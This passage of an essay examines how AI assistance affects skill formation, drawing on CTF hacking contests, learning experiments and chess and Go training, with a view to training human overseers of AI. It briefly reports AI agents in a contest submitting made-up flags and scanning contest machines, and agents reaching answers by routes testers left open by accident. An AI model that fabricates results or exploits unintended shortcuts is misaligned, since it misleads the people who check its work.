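The type of study matters as well. *The role of practice in chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2007) found that reading books and searching databases of past games were important for reaching a high level, while playing against chess programs was not. In hacking, the closest equivalent to using these books and databases is reading write-ups.

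### When can an expert trust a hunch?

Stored patterns let experts make quick judgments that they can't fully explain. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose snap decisions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed that such judgments deserve trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have practiced in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but predicting political events years ahead meets neither, even when the forecaster is experienced.

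Bad feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them. Each new case made him more confident in his hunches. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right.

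Security puzzles are good for developing intuition by these standards, because programs follow fixed rules and the solver usually learns within seconds whether an attack worked. Deciding whether to release an AI system is harder to learn from experience. A reviewer who approves an unsafe system may not find out for months, if ever, and one who blocks a safe system may get no feedback at all.

### Practice that feels harder

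Learners are poor judges of which practice helps them. The psychologist Robert Bjork distinguishes how well people perform during training from how much they retain and can use later. He uses the term "desirable difficulties" for changes that make training slower and more frustrating but improve the long-term result, such as spacing sessions out, mixing different kinds of problems, and trying to produce an answer before seeing it.

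Nate Kornell and Bjork tested the second of these in *Learning Concepts and Categories* (2008). Volunteers studied landscapes by 12 painters, with some painters' works shown one after another and other painters' works mixed together. They then had to say who had painted landscapes they hadn't seen before. Most people did better with the painters whose works had been mixed, yet even after the test most believed that seeing one painter at a time had taught them as much or more.

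Trying to recall an answer has a similar effect. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either read a passage in four sessions, or read it in one and spend the other three recalling it. Five minutes later, the students who had only read remembered more, 83% against 71%. A week later, the students who had only read remembered 40%, while those who had practiced recalling the passage remembered 61%.

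A capture-the-flag (CTF) contest is difficult in two ways. The flaws are of many kinds, so the player has to work out which kind she is looking at before she can choose a method. Nobody shows her the solution until the contest is over. Someone who reads a write-up of the solution first, or gets the answer from an AI, will have an easier time and may feel that they have learned just as much.

But difficulty helps only if the learner can eventually overcome it. A beginner who doesn't know what a memory address is will probably learn very little from staring at a memory-corruption puzzle for two days.

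### What a training venue must offer

This research suggests six requirements for a place where people train. The table applies them to a player who attempts a CTF puzzle and then reads other players' solutions.

| Requirement | The puzzle | The write-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks aimed at the learner's weaknesses, at a level she can manage | Partly: she can choose a category, but the organizers set the same puzzles for everyone | Can reveal a weakness she didn't know about |
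| Her own effort | Yes, if she works without AI | Only if she tries the puzzle first |
| Prompt feedback that shows what went wrong | Prompt, but only right or wrong | Detailed, but late and not always available |
| Repeated tries at similar tasks | Weak: each puzzle usually appears once | Gives her a method to try on old puzzles |
| Patterns that hold in real work | Mostly, though every puzzle has a solution | Shows how others recognized the pattern |
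| A reason to keep going for years | Rankings, teammates and possible jobs | Little, except recognition for the writer |

A puzzle and its write-up each supply what the other lacks. Suppose a player fails a puzzle in which the organizers XORed the flag with a repeating three-byte key. The contest's system only marks her answers wrong, but a write-up shows her that she had the right idea and had assumed a one-byte key. If she then finds an older puzzle with a five-byte key and solves it alone, she has done something close to purposeful practice, which she probably hasn't if she just reads the write-up and moves on. As public write-ups become scarcer, this kind of practice becomes harder without a team or a mentor.

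Two weaknesses of capture-the-flag (CTF) contests matter especially for overseers. A player always knows there is a flaw to find, so she gets no practice in deciding that a system is sound or that a reported flaw is false. She also rarely gets to repeat a task until she can do it reliably. A course or a good coach could provide both kinds of practice.

The motivation to practice may be the hardest part of contests to replace. Ericsson and colleagues cite a study of elite adolescents in which many who gave up competing stayed active in their field but virtually stopped practicing. The same could happen to hackers if rankings no longer reflect their own skill, even with all the old puzzles still available.

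The checklist relies heavily on research from other fields because there is little evidence on security skill. Past players in the CSAW survey rated the skills they had learned as useful, but nobody tested what they could do. None of the studies above measured how many hours it takes to become a competent security tester, or compared people who learned through contests with people who learned in other ways.

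Researchers could now repeat the Chess.com study with hackers, since contest platforms have years of time-stamped records. The older records would be the most useful, because a correct flag in the recent ones no longer shows that the player could have found it without AI.

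## What do learners lose when AI does the solving?

Learners who let AI produce their answers usually do worse afterward when they work alone. Those who ask it for hints or explanations tend to do about as well as people who had no AI, and in some experiments better. These results come from school mathematics, programming, essay writing and a few other fields. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on hacking puzzles, but open contests give points only for the flag, which tempts beginners to have AI solve the puzzles for them, the use that teaches least.

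### The beginner's choice

kabir.au, the former top-ten player, argues that agents leave a beginner with two bad options. If she refuses to use them, she drops down the ranking and gets no visible reward for real effort. If she uses them, she keeps her place but skips the struggle that would have taught her. He writes that beginners come under pressure to use AI "before they have built the instincts the AI is replacing".

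Suppose 100 beginners could each solve about eight puzzles alone or 20 with an agent. If the other 99 work alone, a beginner who switches to an agent moves to first place. If the other 99 use agents, switching keeps her out of last place. Either way, she ranks higher by switching, and the same is true for each of the others. Once they have all switched, no one has gained a place, and they have all stopped practicing.

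Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, puts a similar choice into a small model. A learner's skill z depends on her effort e and her use of AI a:

```
z = L(e, a),   where L(0, a) = 0
```

In this model AI makes each hour of effort more productive, but AI without effort produces no skill at all. Now suppose a contest manages to keep AI out. A place in the final is worth V to the learner, practice costs her κ, and she practices only if

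```
V × (chance that her skill is high enough) − κ > 0
```

If a contestant values a place at 100, and practicing takes effort she values at 30 and gives her a 50% chance of qualifying, she gains 20 on average by practicing. If the contest allows an AI agent that gives her the same chance without practice, she gains 50 on average by letting it do the work.

The model leaves out people who practice for its own sake. The CSAW survey suggests that contests attract many of them, and they may resist the temptation to let AI do the solving.

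A common reply to kabir.au is that beginners can still learn from the puzzles, especially on practice platforms that offer no prizes. He partly agrees, and sends beginners to Hack The Box and to picoGym, picoCTF's permanent practice site, where they have less reason to cheat themselves. But he thinks it was the ranking that motivated people to keep going.

picoCTF's own history gives the practice platforms some support. Kearns and colleagues report that 39,349 people took part while the 2019 contest was running. The organizers then left the puzzles open, and by late 2020 the site had 115,879 registered users and 2,227 classrooms. Far more people wanted the puzzles than wanted the contest. Still, an account is not years of practice, and many of these users had a teacher setting the work. The numbers can't tell us what keeps the small minority going who eventually become experts.

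Puzzle authors have also lost an incentive. Debono points out that an agent can now supply the solution and a write-up as soon as a puzzle appears. An author who designed the puzzle to teach something gets no useful reaction from players who never worked on it. kabir.au expects such authors to move to learning platforms, which would benefit those platforms but leave the contests with fewer puzzles worth solving.

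### picoCTF's returning players

Results from players who enter picoCTF more than once might show whether players are learning less. Kearns and colleagues checked whether these players improved their percentile, the share of the field they beat. Of 800 players whose second contest came before AI tools were common, 84% improved, compared with 41% of the 3,824 whose second contest came after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later players may have relied on AI for their scores without developing the underlying skill.

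This is weak evidence of lost learning, since a wave of strong newcomers can push returning players down even if they have improved. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this, and also suspect that the later group was a broader and less specialized mix of people. They argue that the stronger field alone can't explain a 43-point gap, but they don't estimate how much of the gap it does explain.

The 84% may also be unusually high. The early group covers only players who went from the 2021 contest to the 2022 one, and the organizers expanded the beginner track in 2022. If that brought in many weak teams, returning players would have risen without learning anything. The later 41% is less alarming than it looks beside 84%, because only about half of returning players would have risen if they had just kept pace with the field.

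A more basic problem is that the later players could use AI in the contest that measured their improvement. Someone who relied on an agent and learned nothing should have scored higher, so a drop in percentile is an odd sign of reliance on AI. The drop might instead mean that returning players used AI less than newcomers did.

The newcomers' results are just as hard to interpret. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years. Some may have arrived better prepared after months of asking an AI to explain security concepts, while others may have let an agent solve the challenge during the competition, and picoCTF's organizers can't distinguish the two groups.

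The evidence on unsupervised agents is preliminary but more direct. Some players told the organizers that their agents had submitted made-up flags. The organizers also logged automated scans of the contest's machines and wrong flags submitted faster than a person could type them. Some players clearly weren't checking what their agents did, but finding out whether they could have would require testing them without AI.

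### A chatbot that answers and a tutor that hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without notes or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

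The school had already divided students among ordinary classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Some had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that gave students the answer if they asked. The rest had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had supplied this tutor with the correct solutions and common mistakes.

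| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Chatbot that gives answers | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gives hints | 65% | 32% |

Students with the chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only books, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutor scored more than twice as high as the book group in practice and about the same in the exam, so the tutor avoided the harm but added no learning that the exam measured.

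An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, concluded that the chatbot did harm mainly because students used it as a crutch, rather than because it gave wrong answers. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" Its mistakes sharply lowered students' practice scores, but students did only slightly worse, if at all, on exam problems that matched the ones it tended to get wrong. If the researchers are right, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't solve the problem, and might make copying more attractive.

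The students who had used the chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. High achievers were overoptimistic too, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a site run by the lead researchers' business school. The volunteers who studied landscape painters made a similar mistake when they preferred the easier way of studying.

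The practice problems counted toward students' grades, so copying an answer brought an immediate reward, much as it does in a contest. This makes the experiment more relevant to CTFs than most classroom research. But it covered only one school, and students took the exam right after practice, so it can't show what effect using either tool for a year would have.

### Programmers learning a new library

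In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people closer to security work. More than half of the 52 developers they recruited had coded for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Half of them could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

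The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

The quiz tested understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors in it. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise code written by AI. The gap between developers who used AI and those who didn't was largest in finding errors. The developers without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them.

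Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
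| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of the group without AI. This doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning, because access to AI was assigned randomly but developers chose how to use it. The more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have done well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and two people can't establish that generating code first is the best method.

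The researchers struggled to keep AI out of the control group, even though the study offered participants no prize or ranking to cheat for. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people they had told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, a quarter still used it despite a more explicit warning. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### When AI helps people learn

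Other experiments have found that AI improves learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had about 210 undergraduates spend 35 minutes learning an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay about it. They allowed half the students to use AI, then tested everyone without it. The session raised scores by about one standard deviation for students without AI, and by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more for students with it. A smaller gain remained a week later.

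Students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules in the first test, which could have inflated the result. When Contractor and Reyes removed the rule-breakers, the gain was between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how they identified rule-breaking. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.27 would move an average student to about the 61st percentile of those who had worked without AI.

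In a trial in an undergraduate physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class. Students with the tutor learned more in less time and said they were more engaged, according to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. This is good evidence that AI can teach, since active learning is a well-regarded way of teaching. The trial provides little evidence about how much students learn when a chatbot does their exercises.

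AI probably helped with the essay and hurt in the mathematics class partly because the learners were at different stages. The essay writers started with little knowledge, so clear explanations gave them something to remember. The mathematics students had already heard a teacher's explanation and were supposed to spend the next half hour practicing it. A chatbot that answered the problems took away that practice. A beginner who doesn't know what a memory address is resembles the essay writers, and AI may help her a lot. Once she knows the basics, she is more like the mathematics students and may lose practice she needs if AI solves the problems for her.

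*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that even the essay writers' gains were concentrated among students who asked AI for explanations. Students who had AI write text lost their advantage once they no longer had AI. Like the programmers, the students had chosen how to use AI.

The same review describes a set of trials from 2026 with 1,222 participants in total. People with AI did better at first, but when they later worked alone they did about 0.42 standard deviations worse than people who never had it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user would rank at about the 34th percentile of that comparison group. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions, and those who asked for hints fared better. In another experiment, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved their essays but had no detectable effect on how much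 they learned.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, also found a small gap. In the final round, without AI, people who had asked for AI help earlier solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. The weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help, so this comparison alone can't show that the help slowed them down. The study did show that people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do without it.

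### Months and years of practice

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, while becoming an expert takes thousands of hours. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces resembles an open CTF, since anyone can enter from home and the site can't enforce its rule against AI in contests. Some users also reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams or the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students, both of which keep AI out.

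Yao couldn't see who was using AI, and instead looked for practice that resembled AI use: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after an error. Among users who had not reached either of the two contests, those who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among those who had reached them, the link was smaller and not statistically significant. Recent entrants who competed in the ICPC had slightly higher team scores when their practice had shifted more toward this pattern, though that result was borderline.

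Yao attributes the result to qualifying rounds without AI, which let through people who use AI alongside their own effort and stop those who use it as a substitute. The prospect of such a round may also make people practice properly, and the data can't separate these two effects. The measure of AI use is a bigger weakness, because a programmer who is getting better will also solve more problems at the first attempt. The timing of the change in practice also doesn't closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. And the loss of 18 points is small for something that is supposed to undermine skill.

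A three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026), summarized by Yao, gave some practicing patent lawyers an AI drafting tool. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but they were more likely than juniors in the control group to do either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think the AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. An average effect near zero could therefore hide a group of learners who are falling behind.

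Yao also cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) of call-center workers who used an AI assistant. When the assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned from reading its suggestions while dealing with the customers themselves.

### Losing a skill already learned

All this concerns people who are still learning. Skill loss, where experts get worse at something they could once do, needs separate evidence, and there is very little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found only one study that measured skill loss directly.

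Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without the AI, and the researchers compared these with ones done before the centers introduced it. They measured how often a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

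In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, though the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5.

The researchers didn't assign examinations to AI at random. Once a center has AI, the patients whom doctors still examine without it may be less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients were. The season or some other change over those months could also have affected the results. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for several such differences, but they could adjust only for things they had recorded.

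If the drop is real, it happened quickly and to experienced people, so hiring overseers who trained before AI wouldn't guarantee that their skills will last. But one observational study of a task that depends on spotting things on a moving image is weak evidence about what will happen to security testers.

### Replacing effort or directing it

In these experiments, AI does the clearest harm when it takes over the step the learner was there to practice. In a CTF, that step is usually recognizing the kind of flaw and choosing an attack. With the one-byte XOR puzzle, a chatbot could ask a beginner what she already knows about how the flag begins, which would direct her to the weakness but leave her to work out the key and test it. After solving the puzzle, she might ask why the same attack fails against a random key as long as the message, and the AI's answer would add to what she had learned.

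Having AI check one's work is harder to classify, because deliberate practice requires prompt feedback and AI can provide it. But the four developers who kept asking the assistant to check or fix their code had the lowest quiz scores of all and took the longest. They were letting it find their mistakes as well as report them. An AI that told them only which line to reconsider might have helped them learn more, though Shen and Tamkin didn't test that.

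Even players who mean to use AI well may not do so under time pressure. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues gave 41 players at a 24-hour university CTF an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. Beforehand, 80% expected to work with it by trial and error, and 61% expected to refine solutions with it. In practice, the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this".

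Most players had also said they wanted to understand any code or command from the AI before running it. But during the contest, they typically came back with the output 23 seconds after the AI suggested something to run, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. The puzzles' author read some of the conversations and thought players were acting as little more than a link between the AI and the computer. Some of the weakest teams submitted the same puzzle to the AI repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests in general.

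One player with no experience in any category used the assistant differently, asking it questions and applying the answers to the next task. This player solved several puzzles and had the second-highest score among the complete beginners. Tang and colleagues didn't test anyone without AI afterward, so they can't say how much the player retained. The player said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

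## How did chess and Go players train once machines beat them, and does it carry over?

Chess and Go players have kept improving since machines overtook them. They study with engines, programs that play the game and rate moves, and compete without them. Hackers could copy much of this training. But chess and Go also have a ban on machine help during play and an audience that pays to watch people, and security mostly has neither.

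Machines overtook chess players in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They overtook Go players in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea by four games to one.

### How training changed

Before computers, chess players learned from books, coaches and other members of their local club. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) describe in *Computers and chess masters* how databases of past games changed this. Some players were already using them in the 1980s, and in the 1990s home computers and the internet made them available to most players. A player could look up thousands of games in an opening she wanted to learn, or all the recorded games of her next opponent. Bilalić and colleagues cite the example of Magnus Carlsen, who became the world's top player despite coming from Norway, which had little chess history.

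An engine also gives a player an opponent at any hour. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion in 2006 and 2007, grew up in Russia without an engine. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) quotes his list of what today's players have and he did not, including "strong sparring partners whenever you want to play (and they never get tired)".

Engines also changed how players review their games. An engine can rate every position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, the least valuable piece. Suppose a player is 40 centipawns ahead and the best available move would keep her there, but she plays a different move that leaves her 110 behind. Her move worsened her position by 150 centipawns, or a pawn and a half. The engine shows her the better move and the moves it predicts would follow. Before engines, she might have blamed a later mistake or waited a week for a coach to find the real one.

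An engine doesn't explain why a player's move was bad. She has to work that out herself, and how much she learns probably depends on whether she makes the effort. Analyzing the game before turning on the engine is much like trying a hacking puzzle before reading the write-up. But the player gets better feedback than a hacker gets from a contest, because the engine shows which move was the mistake.

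Before a tournament, players use engines to prepare openings. They look for early moves that the engine rates well and that their opponents probably haven't studied, then memorize the replies. The opening of a professional game can therefore test preparation with an engine more than thinking at the board.

Children now reach grandmaster, the highest title in chess, much younger than they used to. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and nobody beat his record until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months, and Abhimanyu Mishra later lowered it to 12 years and 4 months. Bilalić and colleagues credit engines, home computers and the internet together. But each record reflects one exceptional child, and more children may have been pursuing the title, so the records are weak evidence of how much engines help an ordinary player.

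### Chess computers and the Iron Curtain

Gaessler and Piezunka studied whether training with chess computers made people better at beating other people. They relied on political limits on access to the machines rather than comparing owners with non-owners, because keen players are more likely to buy a computer. The first commercial chess computer, Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players had almost no access to chess computers until about 1989, because the Soviet Union made no competitive machines and a Western embargo on electronics kept foreign ones out.

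The researchers followed over 20,000 players from the two regions through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

| Period | Western Europe | Soviet Union | Change in players' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1976 | No chess computers | No chess computers | No systematic difference |
| 1977–1988 | On sale | Almost none | Western players gained |
| From 1989 | On sale | Arriving | Soviet players caught up |

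Access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points on average. Elo ratings measure playing strength. A novice has about 800 points and the world champion close to 2,900, and the gap between two players predicts how they will do against each other:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))
```

D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. If one gains 11 rating points, D becomes −11 for her, and her expected score rises to 51.6%.

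That is a small gain, but Gaessler and Piezunka think it understates how much chess computers helped the players who used them. They knew whether the computers were on sale in a player's region, but not who owned one. If only a fifth of Western players had used one and the rest had gained nothing, the users would have gained 55 points each.

Western and Soviet players differed in many other ways, and 1989 brought open borders as well as electronics, so a critic could question whether chess computers explain the results. Gaessler and Piezunka partly address this by comparing play with White and Black. Early chess computers always opened the same way as White, which made them dull opponents, so people usually took White themselves when they practiced. If the computers were responsible, players should have improved more with White than with Black. To test this, they evaluated 21 million moves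 with Stockfish, a modern engine. Western players did improve more with White, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the overall improvement in move quality was also too imprecise to rule out chance. Player ratings and the results of games between Western and Soviet players are better evidence.

Kramnik had none of these tools as a boy and still became world champion. The Soviet Union had excellent coaches and plenty of strong players to practice against, and a country with both can evidently train top players without chess computers.

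### Who gained, and what they missed

Only players weaker than the best chess computer on sale benefited. The machines of 1977 played no better than amateurs, but later ones reached grandmaster strength, so they became useful to more players over time. As a check, Gaessler and Piezunka repeated the analysis as if each year's computers were 250 or 500 Elo points stronger than they were. The pattern became much weaker, as it should if the benefit depends on a machine's actual strength.

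By this standard, AI agents are now strong enough to teach nearly every hacker. But someone who plays against a chess computer still has to find her own moves, so she gets practice whether or not she planned to. An agent can finish a hacking puzzle by itself, so someone who wants to practice with one has to decide not to let it do the work.

Chess computers helped most where human partners were scarce. Gaessler and Piezunka found that the benefit was about a quarter smaller in countries with one standard deviation more chess events per player. The computers seem to have substituted for the human partners that isolated players lacked. Something similar could happen in hacking, where players increasingly share solutions on closed chat servers. A student with no team or mentor may gain more from an AI tutor than a member of a good university team would.

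Players with access to chess computers also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they had used some tournaments mainly for practice. Chess could withstand the loss of those entries, but a similar drop might do more harm to hacking contests, because players who stopped entering would also stop writing up solutions and finding teammates.

The result most relevant to overseers is that an opponent's blunders helped all players win, but helped those with access to chess computers less. Gaessler and Piezunka defined a blunder as a move among the worst 10% by centipawns lost, and looked at how often players won after an opponent blundered. A machine doesn't get tired or lose concentration, so a person who trains against it rarely practices punishing that kind of error. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance*, the researchers describe these players as less proficient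 at both recognizing and exploiting human errors. But the evidence is about who won, so it can't show whether players failed to notice a blunder or noticed it and failed to exploit it.

An overseer's job is largely to find errors. If she learns security by studying an AI's correct solutions, she may learn to follow sound arguments without learning to notice bad ones. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that AI might train people better if it occasionally made the kinds of mistakes people make. BBC Science Focus' *AI has dominated chess for 25 years* describes a program of roughly this kind, Maia, which researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell and Microsoft built in 2020 to choose the move a person would probably make, mistakes included.

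Overseers need practice on the mistakes that AI agents make, such as submitting a made-up flag or getting the right answer by a route the tester left open by accident. Copying Maia would therefore not be quite right, because Maia imitates human mistakes, such as a tired player leaving a piece undefended. Someone would have to collect examples of agents' mistakes and update the collection as the models change.

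### Four decades of elite chess

Most of the players in Gaessler and Piezunka's data were well below the top, and the data end in 2000. Bilalić and colleagues analyzed more than 11.6 million decisions that elite players made over about four decades. They looked for the effects of powerful home computers and the internet, which arrived in the late 1990s, and of engines built on neural networks, which arrived in the late 2010s. These engines learn to judge positions instead of following rules that programmers wrote.

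The quality of elite chess play mostly rose at a steady rate, among players of all ages, without the two periods of rapid improvement that researchers had expected. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, probably because they had better access to knowledge and computers. Neural engines have had no clear effect on the best players so far.

Earlier research pointed to sharper changes. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, by Bilalić and Vaci, analyzed 2.8 million decisions and reported substantial gains from both home computers and neural engines. The later study has four times as much data, so its finding on neural engines deserves more weight. Bilalić and colleagues also cite Strittmatter and colleagues (2020), who found that world champions and their opponents improved faster from the mid-1990s. The long upward trend is settled, but it is still unclear when the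 gains came.

Players believe the neural engines changed how they play. In 2019 Carlsen, then world champion, credited AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, with making him "a very different player in terms of style". He may be right even if his moves were no more accurate on average. Top players also have little room to improve, so a real benefit could be too small to detect.

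The quality of elite chess was rising steadily before engines were strong, so engines can't account for all of the improvement. More people also took up the game, and each generation built on what earlier players had worked out. By the early 2000s, top players admitted they could no longer beat the best programs on an ordinary home computer, yet their own play kept improving. This suggests that being outclassed by a machine isn't enough to make people stop developing their skill.

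The late-1990s jump among young players also fits Campitelli and Gobet's finding that databases mattered for reaching a high level and games against programs did not. But these players got game databases, online opponents and strong engines at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A well-kept archive of old puzzles and write-ups may be as useful to hackers as a clever AI tutor.

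### Go after AlphaGo

Go players had less time to adjust, because few expected a machine to beat a top professional as early as 2016. A team from the University at Albany and Seoul National University examined nearly 750,000 moves from professional games and found that players made better decisions when they drew on moves AI suggested (Treacy, 2025, *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*).

AlphaGo's victory over Lee seems to have helped players less than the tools that came later. Play improved more after Go programs became available to the public in 2017 than it had after AlphaGo's win. Professionals could study AlphaGo's games and got some new ideas from them, but they couldn't enter a position from one of their own games and see AlphaGo's move. The public programs show the preferred move in any position and the estimated chance of winning, so players could use them to correct their mistakes.

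Most young men in South Korea have to do military service, and professional Go players in the army lacked access to the programs while their rivals were using them. Players with access improved more than those without it, which suggests that the gains did not come merely from new ideas spreading through the Go world. But soldiers presumably also have less time to practice, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the programs.

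Less skilled professionals benefited more from the programs than the strongest ones did, much as weaker players had in chess. The gains were also larger early in the game, where players can use moves they memorized at home, so some of the improvement may be better recall of the openings the AI plays most often. This is hard to rule out because the team judged human moves against an AI's choices, and a player who copies the AI without understanding its moves would still score well.

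### A human win over a Go engine

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the engine KataGo two games to one in Seoul. PC Gamer's September article *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls the win an encouraging sign of human capabilities. The win was impressive, but the terms strongly favored Shin.

According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started each game with two stones already on the board, a lead worth about 17 points. He had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Neither Lee nor China's Ke Jie had a head start when AlphaGo beat them in 2016 and 2017, respectively.

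Even with these advantages, Shin lost the first game, resigning after 245 moves, according to 이's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026). He won the second by 4.5 points. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), he began the third with an estimated 99% chance of winning and finished 11.5 points ahead.

Shin won the second and third games, but if the two stones were worth 17 points, KataGo made up about 12 of them in the second and five or six in the third. He may have given some of those points away on purpose, since a player who is ahead can trade points for safety.

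Shin's tactics in the second game were sensible against a stronger opponent. He chose a long, well-known opening sequence that quickly filled part of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He then tried to keep the position under control.

羊城晚报 also describes a problem that strong Go players have against engines. When an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, its human opponent assumes the engine has already worked out what comes next, and so tends to avoid the fight. An overseer reading an agent's work could easily fall into the same habit. If she assumes that every odd step has a good reason, she will miss some real mistakes.

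Shin credited his recovery to playing his own Go after imitating AI in the first game, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). His account fits the idea that copying a machine's moves is less useful than understanding them, but two games are weak evidence, and he had a head start in both. He told reporters that he would like to try again on less favorable terms.

### What a 700-point gap means

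The same Elo formula gives an idea of what people face in an even game. Suppose a chess engine has a rating 700 points above that of a top human player. For the human, D is 700:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(700/400))
               = 1 / (1 + 56.2)
               = 0.017
```

If we assume a rating gap of 700 points for illustration, the human can expect to score about 1.7 points in 100 games, for example from three or four draws and no wins. The rating formula is less trustworthy when the gap is this wide, because people and engines rarely play each other in rated games.

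Better training makes a big difference against other people but hardly any against the engine. The 11 rating points that Gaessler and Piezunka found would raise the human's expected score against the engine from 1.7% to 1.9%. A gain of 100 points, which would be enormous for a top player, would raise it to 3.1%. Against a human who was previously an equal, the same 100 points would raise a player's expected score from 50% to 64%.

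This gap limits how well anyone can check an engine's moves by judgment alone. When a grandmaster prefers a different move from a much stronger engine's, she is usually wrong and can't tell when she is right. She can confirm a forced checkmate by following the moves to the end, but she has no practical way to verify a quiet pawn move whose benefit will appear 20 moves later. Stockfish can evaluate up to 70 million possible moves a second. To check such a pawn move in practice, she would run the engine for longer or use a different one.

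Chess training is a success because its goal is to produce people who can beat other people. An overseer's job is closer to approving an engine's moves before it plays them, which nobody asks grandmasters to do. An improvement like the one in chess could therefore make overseers far more skilled than their predecessors and still leave them unable to judge some of the AI's work.

### Does it carry over to security?

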